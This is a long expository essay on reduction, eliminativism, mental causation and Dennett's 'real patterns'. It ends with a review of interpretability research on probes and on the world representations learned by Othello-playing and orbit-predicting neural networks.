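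In 1981, Clifford Hooker separated the derivation from the question of what exists. On his account, scientists first use the new theory's vocabulary to build a counterpart of the old theory, then compare the counterpart with the original. If the match is close, it is natural to say that the old and new terms refer to the same things. If it is poor, the new theory replaces the old one. There is a range of outcomes in between, because matches vary in closeness.

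The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland took up this idea, and Patricia Churchland used it in *Mind-brain reduction* (1982) to place examples from the history of science along a range. Temperature is near the end where the old theory survives, although the thermodynamics around it needed some correction.

The planets also survived, though astronomers had to correct much more of what they believed about them. Ptolemy had them circling the Earth, and ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. Yet Copernicus could still point at Mars and say that Ptolemy had got its path wrong. The same revolution removed the celestial sphere, the turning shell that supposedly carried the stars, which had no place in Newton's infinite universe. Churchland points out that people had thought they could see the sphere turn every night, so even something that seems observable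 can be something a theory posits.

Genes belong further along the spectrum. Gregor Mendel inferred from the proportions of different kinds of pea plants that parents pass on traits in separate units, and molecular biologists later found stretches of DNA that do most of what those units were supposed to do. The match is loose, because one stretch can help to make several proteins, and some inherited differences come from DNA that only regulates other DNA. Biologists still use the word "gene", but they have changed much of what they say about genes. In 1982 Churchland thought that Mendelian and molecular genes could not yet be identified with each other, and that future changes to both theories might or might not bring them together.

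Churchland puts Newtonian mass near the other end. In Newton's physics, mass belongs to a body by itself, but she says that in Einstein's it is a relation between the body and a frame of reference. She concludes that if Einstein is right, there is no Newtonian mass. This example is less secure than she suggests, because most physicists now use "mass" for a quantity that is the same in every frame and behaves very much like Newton's at low speeds. If we take that quantity as the counterpart of Newtonian mass, then mass survived the change of theory.

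Phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release, can't be saved by identifying it with something in the new theory. Antoine Lavoisier showed that things take in part of the air when they burn. Someone could insist that phlogiston is really oxygen, but oxygen goes into the burning thing instead of coming out, and it comes from the air instead of the fuel. The same problem arises for caloric, a weightless fluid that was supposed to make things hot. Its defenders held that no process could create or destroy it, but in 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon with a blunt tool produced heat for as long as the horses kept the machine turning. Caloric can't be the energy of moving molecules, because that energy isn't a fluid and work can produce heat. People who believed in caloric also believed in temperature, which the new theory kept, so replacing a theory doesn't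 always remove everything it spoke of.

People stopped believing in witches because they found better explanations of illness and failed harvests, and no longer needed witches to explain anything. The women whom neighbours accused were real, but none of them had the power to do harm by magic, so there was no reason to call anyone a witch.

Churchland doubts that anyone will find formal criteria for deciding where a case falls on the range. Whether scientists keep an old term depends partly on how much confusion keeping it would cause and partly on their desire to publicise a theory or win grants. She thinks it matters little where a case falls, as long as the new theory explains more. That attitude is reasonable for mass, but less satisfying for somebody who wants to know whether people have beliefs.

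### Could the old posit be something in the new theory?

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) call a change of theory *ontologically conservative* if the new theory keeps the old posits or reduces them to its own, and *ontologically radical* if it does not. To tell which has happened, they look for something in the new theory that the old posits could be identified with. If everything there seems "deeply and fundamentally different", the change was radical and the old posits don't exist. They used this criterion to argue that if certain neural networks are the right model of human memory, then beliefs, like caloric, will turn out not to exist.

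They admit that philosophers have no plausible general rule for when a change of theory justifies eliminating the old theory's posits. The difference between two posits is hard to measure, so the verdict is bound to be what they call a judgement call.

Philosophers disagree widely about how much a theory must change before we should say that the things the old one spoke of don't exist. Paul Feyerabend thought that quite small differences in theory could be enough for such a radical change. William Lycan was willing to give up large parts of what common sense says about belief and still hold that the word refers vaguely to some inner state, which psychology will one day describe properly. Ramsey and colleagues reject both views. Feyerabend's would make elimination too easy, since it could eliminate even the planets Ptolemy described, while Lycan's seems to imply that phlogiston exists and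 is simply oxygen, which chemists had described very wrongly.

Stephen Stich, one of the three, came to think that arguments of this kind lacked a step. In *What is Folk Psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1993) observed that eliminativists claim both that the everyday theory of the mind is seriously mistaken and that beliefs don't exist, but seldom explain how the second claim follows from the first. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich argued that the step depends on a theory of reference, an account of what makes a word stand for a thing.

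One such theory holds that a word stands for whatever fits most of what its users say about it. If psychologists found that nothing in people's heads fits most of what we say about beliefs, "belief" would stand for nothing. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a rival theory in the 1970s. On their theory, a word can stand for whatever its first users were in contact with when they introduced it, even if they were badly wrong about its nature. "Belief" could then stand for some state of the brain that hardly anyone has described correctly. As with free will, two people who hold different theories of what words stand for could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether there are beliefs.

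An example from the history of chemistry shows that the answer is not always clear. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley collected a gas in which candles burned brightly, and called it "dephlogisticated air", or air without phlogiston. Philip Kitcher has argued that the phrase sometimes referred to oxygen, as when Priestley described breathing the gas, and sometimes to nothing, because its user was relying on the theory to define it.

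Philosophers usually test theories of reference against intuitions about imaginary cases, and Stich saw no reason why these intuitions should decide what exists. In 2004 he and three colleagues reported that students in Hong Kong and the United States tended to have different intuitions about some of Kripke's cases. Stich suspected that in many past changes of theory, no fact settled in advance whether the things the old theory posited existed, and that the outcome depended partly on personalities and politics.

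This goes too far for the clear cases. If a theory of reference implied that there are witches, we would reject the theory and continue to deny that witches exist. The choice of a theory of reference matters when some of what people said was true and much of it false, but belief will probably be such a case if psychologists turn out to be badly wrong about it.

Willard Quine and Richard Rorty doubted that the difference between reduction and elimination was deep, as Tümkaya (2026) recalls in *Method Before Ontology*. Rorty held that we could in principle deny that there are tables and talk only of particles, and that we keep talking about tables because stopping would be impractical. Tümkaya concludes that eliminativism began mainly as a method for revising or retiring psychological concepts under pressure from science, and argues against William Ramsey, who now defines it as a claim about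 what does not exist. The method is hard to object to, since few people think everyday psychology should be immune from revision, and most of the controversy is about Ramsey's version.

### Is folk psychology a failing theory?

Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) argues that folk psychology is a theory, and a bad one, which neuroscience will probably replace. Folk psychology is our everyday way of explaining people by their "propositional attitudes", which are states such as believing that it will rain or hoping that the shop is open, whose content a sentence can express. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that if nobody has such states, historians would be wrong to say that Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to end slavery, or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy.

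The idea that folk psychology is a theory, though it doesn't feel like one, owes a lot to a story by Wilfrid Sellars. In the story, our ancestors can talk only about public objects and behaviour until a genius named Jones proposes that clever behaviour comes from silent inner episodes, rather like speech. He teaches the others to explain one another's behaviour this way, and eventually they learn to report their own episodes without first observing how they behave. They would then talk just as we do, but if Jones was wrong, all their reports could be false. Sellars did not think this had happened, but he used the story to argue that being able to say at once what you believe doesn't prove that there are beliefs.

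Stich and Ravenscroft describe several ways of denying that folk psychology is a theory. Some philosophers say that its main purpose is to warn, promise and congratulate. Eliminativists usually accept that it does these things but answer that it also explains behaviour. Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman proposed that we predict what other people will do by imagining ourselves in their place and seeing what we would decide. If so, we may not need a theory of the mind, and there may be none that could be false. But their proposal only describes how we reach our predictions. Patricia Churchland gives the example of a bus driver who stops at Cordova Street because he heard the bell and believed that somebody wanted to get off. That explanation is a claim about causes, so it could be wrong however we arrived at it.

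Paul Churchland's first complaint about folk psychology is that its scope is too narrow. It explains almost nothing about why we sleep, how we learn, what goes wrong in mental illness or how someone can hit a moving car with a snowball. Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied in 1985 that nobody should expect one theory to cover all this. This is fair, since a theory of tides isn't worse for failing to explain earthquakes. But learning is harder to set aside, because it is how people get most of their beliefs.

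Churchland also argued that folk psychology has stagnated, since the ancient Greeks explained one another much as we do. In over two thousand years, the main change has been that people use it to explain less, having stopped attributing storms and rivers to the moods of gods. Horgan and Woodward replied that it has changed in other ways, since many people now explain behaviour by unconscious beliefs and motives. In any case, a lack of change is a bad sign only if the theory is failing, and people may have kept it because it works.

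Folk psychology does seem to work remarkably well. Passengers rely on the driver to stop, and two people who agree on the phone to meet at a station next Tuesday usually both turn up. Jerry Fodor emphasised such successes, and no neuroscientist could make these predictions from the state of somebody's brain. An eliminativist can answer that false theories also make successful predictions. Ptolemy's astronomy gave fairly good positions for the planets, and Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15 per cent too low. So a theory's success doesn't prove that everything it refers to exists. But a replacement for folk psychology would have to explain why we can predict so much by talking of beliefs, and the better it did so, the more likely it would be to contain something worth calling a belief.

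Churchland's third complaint was that beliefs and desires fit badly with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly support one another, but he saw little prospect of matching sentence-like beliefs to anything in the brain. Many philosophers are functionalists, who think no such match is necessary because they define a belief by its typical causes and effects, which quite different physical states could have. Churchland objected that this defence could protect any theory. An alchemist could have said that the "spirits" in metals were functional states too, so chemistry could not refute them. But something defined by its causes and effects exists only if something has those causes and effects. Phlogiston fails this test because nothing leaves a burning metal and makes it heavier by leaving. Research has yet to settle whether anything in the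 brain does what beliefs are supposed to do, so functionalism makes it possible for belief to survive but doesn't guarantee it.

Critics also argue that eliminativism refutes itself. Anyone who sincerely says that there are no beliefs must believe it, so what they say is false. Tümkaya notes that C. D. Broad dismissed an early form of eliminativism as self-defeating. Churchland replied to the objection with a parody about vital spirit, the force that people once thought made bodies alive. A defender of vital spirit could say that anyone who denies it must lack it, and so must be dead and unable to make meaningful statements. This argument fails because the defender assumes that only vital spirit can keep a person alive. Churchland thought that critics of eliminativism likewise assume that only a belief can make an utterance a sincere assertion.

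The parody answers the quick argument, but biologists can explain what keeps people alive without appealing to vital spirit. Eliminativists have no comparable account of what it is to assert something, mean it or have evidence for it without believing anything. Their position is coherent, but they can't fully state it in its own terms until they have such an account.

### Skipping the levels between

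In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett uses the term *greedy reductionism* for what people do when they hurry to connect everything to the lowest level and skip the levels between. This is one way of reaching eliminative conclusions too soon. He thinks it is right to explain minds by simpler things that have no minds, but not to skip levels in doing so. His example of a greedy reductionist is the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to explain all learning by one simple process, in which the consequences of an action make it more or less likely to happen again. Dennett accepts that animals learn in this way, but objects to the idea that it could explain everything in a single step.

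A reductionist who skips levels may miss something that appears only at a skipped level. A single gas molecule has a speed and an energy but no temperature, so someone who examined the molecules one at a time would never find temperature. They would have to average over a great many molecules, which is why deriving the gas law required statistics as well as Newton's laws. Similarly, the fact that no neuron believes anything is weak evidence that people have no beliefs.

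Patricia Churchland expected psychology and neuroscience to correct each other as they developed, as classical and molecular genetics had. She thought the psychology that neuroscientists eventually explained might differ a good deal from the one we use now.

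## If the parts do all the causing, what do higher-level descriptions add?

Suppose neuroscientists find brain states that match beliefs and desires so closely that nobody wants to deny that beliefs and desires exist. Beliefs and desires might still cause nothing. When a thirsty woman reaches for a glass, nerve cells make her muscles contract, and other cells make those nerve cells fire. If the cells are enough to move her arm, her thirst seems to play no part in causing the movement.

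The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into the *exclusion argument*, which has three premises:

1. *Completeness*: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. *Distinctness*: higher-level properties, such as being thirsty, depend on physical properties but are not identical with them.
3. *No overdetermination*: physical events do not regularly have two sufficient causes.

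The movement of the woman's arm is a physical event, so by completeness some state of her brain is enough to cause it. By distinctness, her thirst is not that state. If the thirst caused the movement too, the movement would have two sufficient causes, and so would everything else that people do because of what they want or believe. The third premise rules this out, so her thirst does not move her arm. Kim thinks the only way to produce an intention is to produce the brain state it depends on, which is another physical event, so her thirst cannot cause an intention to drink either.

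According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), defenders of completeness point out that physicists have explained a great many events without needing a separate mental cause. The case for the third premise is that, although two members of a firing squad may each fire a fatal shot, it would be a strange coincidence if every action had two sufficient causes in this way.

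The argument applies not only to minds but to any property that different physical arrangements can produce, including those that biologists and geologists study. It would also undermine Yudkowsky's test for explaining away, which is whether the socks are among the causes of his belief in them. If being a sock never causes anything, the test no longer separates socks from gnomes. Some philosophers, including Jerry Fodor, find this reassuring. Erosion plainly carves valleys, they reason, so the argument must contain a mistake, though others reply that someone still has to find it.

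### Which premise to give up

Emergentists reject completeness. They think complex systems have new causal powers that the physics of their parts does not account for. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that if completeness conflicts with our established ways of explaining things, many of which mention mental states, we should reject completeness. A serious problem with this reply is that it implies some nerve cells fire when the physical conditions are not enough to make them fire, and physiologists have not found any that do.

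Identity theorists reject distinctness and say that thirst is the brain state. Multiple realisation makes this view hard to defend. An octopus can presumably be in pain, but its nervous system is very unlike ours, so pain can't be identical with one kind of human brain state. Some identity theorists answer that human pain and octopus pain are two similar properties that share a name. Kim ended up rejecting distinctness for most of the mind. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he held that mental properties, except for how experiences feel, reduce to physical ones once we define them by their causes and effects.

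Other philosophers keep both of these premises and question the third. The brain state brings the thirst with it, so the two are not independent causes like the two gunmen. When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both Gus and his foot hurt her, and this is no coincidence. Perhaps everything thirst can do is likewise part of what the brain state can do. These philosophers either accept that the movement has two sufficient causes or deny that causes so closely related count as two. *Causal Exclusion and Overdetermination* (2013) defends the first option against several objections from Kim, including that it makes mental properties dispensable.

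That objection still applies even if the woman's thirst does cause her to reach. If her brain state would have moved her arm anyway, a scientist who described that state completely might have no reason to mention thirst.

### What physics would leave out

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gives a reason to mention the higher level, using the example of Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. If a silver coin and a coin of cheap metal have the same face value, people spend the cheap one and hoard the silver. Every payment is a physical event, but people can pay by handing over strings of shell beads or dollar bills, or by signing a cheque. To say what all payments have in common, a physicist would have to write "this arrangement of particles, or that one, or that one", until the list covered every kind of money that people could ever use. Fodor calls such a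 description "wildly disjunctive".

He therefore separates two claims that reductionists tend to treat as one. He accepts *token physicalism*, the claim that each particular payment is a physical event. But he rejects *type physicalism*, the claim that "payment" corresponds to a category that physicists use in their laws. Many true descriptions correspond to no such category. For example, many objects have travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about them as a group.

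Economists could get rid of exceptions to their laws by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but then they would have no general laws left. Fodor thinks it is better to keep the general law and let a lower-level science explain the exceptions. For example, a psychological law can fail because of a physiological lapse that is of no interest to psychologists.

On this view, we would need psychology even if neurons were easy to see, because neurologists would still group brain states in ways that cut across the groups psychologists need.

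In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) distinguishes the claim that physics can explain every event that other sciences explain from the claim that physics can explain every law of those sciences. Fodor's argument doesn't undermine the claim about events. Fodor even says that the real point of reduction is to show how physical mechanisms make events conform to the higher-level laws.

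### Jade

*Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) uses Fodor's argument against him. If the physical list is too mixed to be a proper scientific kind, and pain occurs exactly when something on the list does, then pain should also be too mixed to be one.

His example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose millions of green samples seem to support the law "jade is green", but the records show that every sample was jadeite. We would then have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite. If evidence about one part of a mixed category always supported claims about the whole category, we could find support for almost any claim. Every green emerald would support "everything that is an emerald or a raven is green", which implies that ravens are green.

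Kim thinks that pain is in the same position. Suppose psychologists find that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. This happens because of how human brains work, so the finding gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains work quite differently. On his view, there could be a science of human pain and a science of Martian pain, but no science of pain in general.

This is much milder than eliminativism. Kim says there are still pains, just as there are still pieces of jade, and he groups pain with tables and adding machines rather than with phlogiston and witches. Tables exist even though nobody has discovered laws about tables as such. He doubts that the word "pain" picks out a single property with causal powers of its own. He also describes an alternative, on which pain survives as the mixed physical property, and says he isn't promoting either view.

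Fodor later replied, "So then, why is there anything except physics?" In *Why is there anything except physics?*, Loewer (2009) points out that Fodor wavered over whether the independence of the other sciences is a fact about the world or only about what we can know. Loewer thinks the first view would answer Fodor's question but is "immensely implausible".

Temperature is a problem for Kim. A gas, a piece of copper and a box of radiation have very different parts, but heat flows from hotter to colder in all of them, and physicists rightly expect a new material to behave the same way. Kim could answer that statistical physics has found what these cases share, so they are less varied than they seemed. That seems right, but then differences in the parts don't by themselves show that a category is unscientific, because the cases may share something else that explains why they behave alike.

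People accept money, whatever it is made of, because they expect others to accept it. Brass and silicon adding machines both add because engineers built them to. Batterman asked a similar question about rainbows: why do differences between showers matter so little? For pain, the explanation might be natural selection, since animals that avoid injury tend to live longer. But selection would support only some generalisations. We could expect pain to make most animals withdraw from whatever is hurting them, without expecting pains at random intervals to make them all anxious.

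### The pigeon and the scarlet target

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, defends an *interventionist* account of causation, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention changes X from outside without affecting Y except through X. A doctor who tosses a coin to decide which patients get a drug comes close to this, because the toss affects their health only through the drug.

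An example from Stephen Yablo shows how this bears on the exclusion argument. Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else, sees a scarlet target and pecks. According to the Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo thinks it is better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, and even that the claim about scarlet is false.

Sophie still pecks if the trainers swap the target for a crimson one, but not if they swap it for a blue one. So whether she pecks depends on whether the target is red. If we know only that a target is not scarlet, we can't predict whether she will peck, since it could be crimson or blue. "Coloured" is too broad, because it covers both red and blue. Yablo calls a cause *proportional* to its effect when it includes what made the difference and leaves out what did not.

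Thirst may be related to the woman's brain state as red is to scarlet. If a few of her neurons had fired slightly earlier, she would have been in a different brain state, but she would still have been thirsty and reached for the glass. If she had not been thirsty, she would not have reached for it. This reply rejects the assumption behind the third premise, that a sufficient physical cause leaves no causal role for a higher-level property. The target's scarlet color was enough to make Sophie peck, but that doesn't make its redness irrelevant.

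Taken strictly, Yablo's reasoning implies that if the scarlet colour did not cause the peck, then the brain state did not cause the woman to reach, which is hard to reconcile with completeness. *Contrastive mental causation* calls this problem "downward exclusion" and tries to solve it by relating causes to contrasts. On this kind of account, the target's being scarlet rather than blue made Sophie peck, while its being scarlet rather than crimson made no difference. Both the colour and the shade can then be causes.

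A complete physical description also does at least as well as "red". Someone who knew what Sophie does when she sees each shade could answer every question that "red or not red" answers. In later work, Woodward says only that proportionality permits us to use higher-level descriptions, not that it requires us to, and he points out that nobody ever has the complete physical description. That is a good reason to talk about thirst, but it depends on the limits of our knowledge, and Fodor wanted a reason that depends on how the world is structured.

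Michael Baumgartner objected that testing whether a woman's thirst makes a difference requires changing it while holding other possible causes fixed, and nobody can change her thirst while holding fixed the brain state it depends on. Woodward answered that the experimenter doesn't have to hold a property's own physical basis fixed. This is reasonable, because someone testing the effect of a target's redness can paint it blue without having to keep it scarlet.

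Kim would still not have been satisfied, because he thought that causing something means producing it, not just making a difference to it. He and Woodward could agree on the result of every experiment and still disagree about whether thirst is a cause. But experiments can show which description is proportional. If the trainers had taught Sophie to peck only at scarlet things, "scarlet" would be the right description of the cause and "red" too broad.

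In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) imagines a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people read English, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd more than changing its colour or typeface. Dennett thinks that anyone who finds a predictive pattern like this has found a causal power.

### Real patterns

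*Real Patterns* is mainly about what makes a pattern real instead of merely apparent. Dennett's answer uses data compression. A pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone ever comes up with it.

Suppose a row of 1,000 ones and zeros alternates except for errors in ten places. Listing every digit takes 1,000 bits. Another way to describe the row is to give the rule "alternate, starting with one" and the positions of the errors. Each position takes ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the ten errors take about 100 bits. The rule adds perhaps a few dozen more. This description is less than a fifth as long as the list, and it still reproduces every digit.

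With 100 errors, listing their places would take 1,000 bits and save nothing. A more efficient code leaves out the order of the errors, which doesn't matter. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten places out of 1,000, so 78 bits are enough for ten errors, and even 250 errors need only a little over 800 bits. At 500 randomly placed errors, the row looks like a series of coin tosses, and no code that starts from the rule is likely to help. Dennett makes the same point with six pictures of black and white bars with different amounts of random noise. In one picture the bars are almost perfect, but in the last nobody can see them, and describing them no longer saves anything.

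Dennett argues that a system of names has to work in general, so we can't shorten any data we like just by naming it, for example by calling the row "Alf" and sending three letters. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rows of this length, and a system that named every one would need names about as long as the rows themselves.

His next example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every step, a square turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it was if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. The rule includes nothing about movement, but one group of five squares, called a *glider*, reappears after four steps one square further along the diagonal. People who play with the grid soon talk about gliders travelling, and about "eaters" that destroy them. This lets them make quick predictions, but the predictions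 are risky because stray squares can break a glider.

One can even build a chess-playing computer out of such groups. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing version would take about ten trillion squares, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each square were a millimetre wide. An observer who knows only the rule would have to work out trillions of squares, step after step, to predict what comes next. Although the squares do all the causing, an observer who realises that the grid is playing chess can ignore them and predict its move in seconds by looking for a good one.

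Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if somebody throws a brick at him, but nobody could predict it by tracing light from the brick through his eyes and nerves. Paul Churchland expects neuroscientists to find a better pattern that will replace this one. Dennett agrees that they will be able to predict some things that now look like noise. But he thinks a description that lists nearly every neuron would take so much work to use that people might well keep the old one despite its errors.

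### Whose patterns, and how many?

Critics object that this makes what exists depend on what observers care about. Dennett does allow interests a role. One gambler may bet on a simple pattern and put up with many errors, while another bets on a complicated pattern with fewer. Both can get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of their patterns is real. But neither gambler can make a pattern exist by wanting it to. Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see.

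Dennett makes a larger concession about minds. Two people might ascribe somewhat different beliefs to a woman called Ella, and both might predict her behavior well over the years, each treating the other's occasional successes as luck. They might disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, or even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. This is strange if you think Ella either has a belief or doesn't, but it would arise only if the two interpretations did equally well in the long run, and Dennett doesn't show that this ever happens.

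The other common objection is that there are far too many patterns. McAllister asks how we can tell which of the many patterns in data are evidence of something in the world. If a coin happens to land alternately heads and tails 30 times, the sequence is easy to compress, but it would be a mistake to use it to bet on the next toss.

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross add two conditions that deal with both objections. A real pattern must be *projectible*, meaning that some physically possible device could use it to predict things beyond the data already collected. The run of coin tosses fails this condition. A real pattern must also provide information that no other real pattern provides with less computation. This rules out an object made up of the Eiffel Tower and somebody's left shoe, because we can make the same predictions more easily from the tower and the shoe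 separately. A glider passes, because working out where it will go by calculating every square takes more computation.

Because these conditions refer to possible devices, a pattern can be real even if no human is interested in it. But they still make what exists depend on how hard things are to compute. An imaginary being that could calculate every square effortlessly would have no use for gliders. Ladyman and Ross can reply that no such being is physically possible, but some philosophers will doubt that limits on computers should determine what exists. It is easier to accept that these limits determine which descriptions are worth using.

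Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to the reality of his patterns, and proposes a stricter test based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program should be able to do the translation. With a long enough code book, somebody could read a game of chess into the movements of the clouds, but they would have to add a new entry for every move. For the chess player in the Game of Life, they would need only one set of rules for translating squares into moves, and it would work for the whole game.

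## How can one test whether a higher-level description is true of a network?

Someone who builds a chess player in the Game of Life knows which cells stand for which pieces, but nobody assigns meanings to the activations of a trained neural network. A researcher who suspects that a network adds numbers or keeps track of a game has to find a translation from activations to sums or pieces, and then show that the translation isn't their own invention.

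### Reading information out

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. They run the network on thousands of inputs, record the activations and label each record with the right answer, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe then gives the right answer for new inputs, the activations contain that information. A *linear* probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small network.

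We learn little from a successful probe about what the network does with the information. Suppose a network takes in three numbers and outputs the sum of the first two. Its first layer may still carry the third number, and a probe could read it there perfectly, even though changing that number would never change the output.

A probe can also succeed because the information was easy to get from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor, which is how well one can predict the answer from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, which is how well one can predict it from the whole input. What matters is the share of the possible gain that the probe achieves:

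(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0.6 represents a quarter of the possible gain if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but about nine-tenths if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.65. In one of Garg's tests, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the possible gain rose slightly, from 78 to 82 per cent. The lower score alone therefore doesn't show that the network's internal states had become less informative.

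Even a highly accurate probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. To test this, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes to match.

### The Othello network

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

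Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million lists of random legal moves. Its input used only 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and included no board or rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Another version, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time, so the network had not simply memorised games.

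Linear probes read the colour of the discs poorly. They got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, little better than the roughly 27 per cent they got wrong in an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7 per cent wrong in the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a common worry that the nonlinear probe may have computed the board instead of reading it. Results from the untrained network partly answer this worry, because the same kind of probe got about 26 per cent of squares wrong there, so it could not work out the board from just any activations.

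Li and colleagues then adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They let the network continue from there and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Without the edit, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. With the edit, the average was 0.12. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in the network's training data.

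A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a much simpler translation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent, because a black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is. An activation that is high for "mine" is high for a black disc on one turn and low for the same disc on the next, so no fixed set of weights can turn it into "black".

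Editing became simpler too. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" on that square, a single list of numbers, to the activations in each layer. The network then averaged 0.10 wrong moves per position, compared with 0.02 when they erased a disc in the same way.

So the experiments corrected the description of the network. It represents the state of the board and uses it to predict moves, but it doesn't record discs as black or white. The order of events also needed correcting. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the right moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board.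 Late in a game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with only 0.112 errors per position, so the network seems to use both methods.

### World model or shortcuts?

According to *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello work to support the view that language models build models of the world, and connected this with understanding. The paper accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it in prediction, but argues that calling this representation a "world model" doesn't show that the network understands.

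Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers have begun to agree on a modest definition, under which a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. The Othello network has a world model in that sense. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them recover the layout of the board.

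In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. They argue that if a network has learned how the world behind its data works, this should show in how it learns something new from a few examples. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network a little further on a small sample of labelled games, and looked at its answers for other games. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different answers. On scales where 1 is perfect, the language model scored 0.70 for same-board lists and 0.62 for different-board lists. A network with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same extra training, so learning to predict legal moves had not made the network any more likely to sort games by their boards.

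The networks seemed to sort boards by which moves were legal next, and they tended to treat quite different boards alike when those boards allowed the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one network to output the whole board, it got squares wrong, but the incorrect board often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

In their other example, they trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them, m₁m₂/r². The program found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend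 on distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced this failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training nothing in the tokens showed which positions were neighbours. The network only partly learned which bins were close together, and without accurate distances it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler did in the 17th century. When they also restricted its input to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a long curve, and they found Newtonian forces in its activations.

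Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces predict the same orbits, so accurate predictions could not have shown which of the two each network used. Vafa and colleagues were right that accuracy doesn't prove a network has learned a deeper model, but Liu and colleagues showed that failing to learn one isn't a general limit of such networks.

The Othello results conflict less than they appear to, because they come from different tests. Editing the network's internal representation of the board tests whether the network uses it to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network relies on the board when it learns a new task. A network could do the first without the second, because its original training depended only on which moves were legal. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and with a small dataset those changes may favor whatever is easiest to learn, even if the network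 represents the board.

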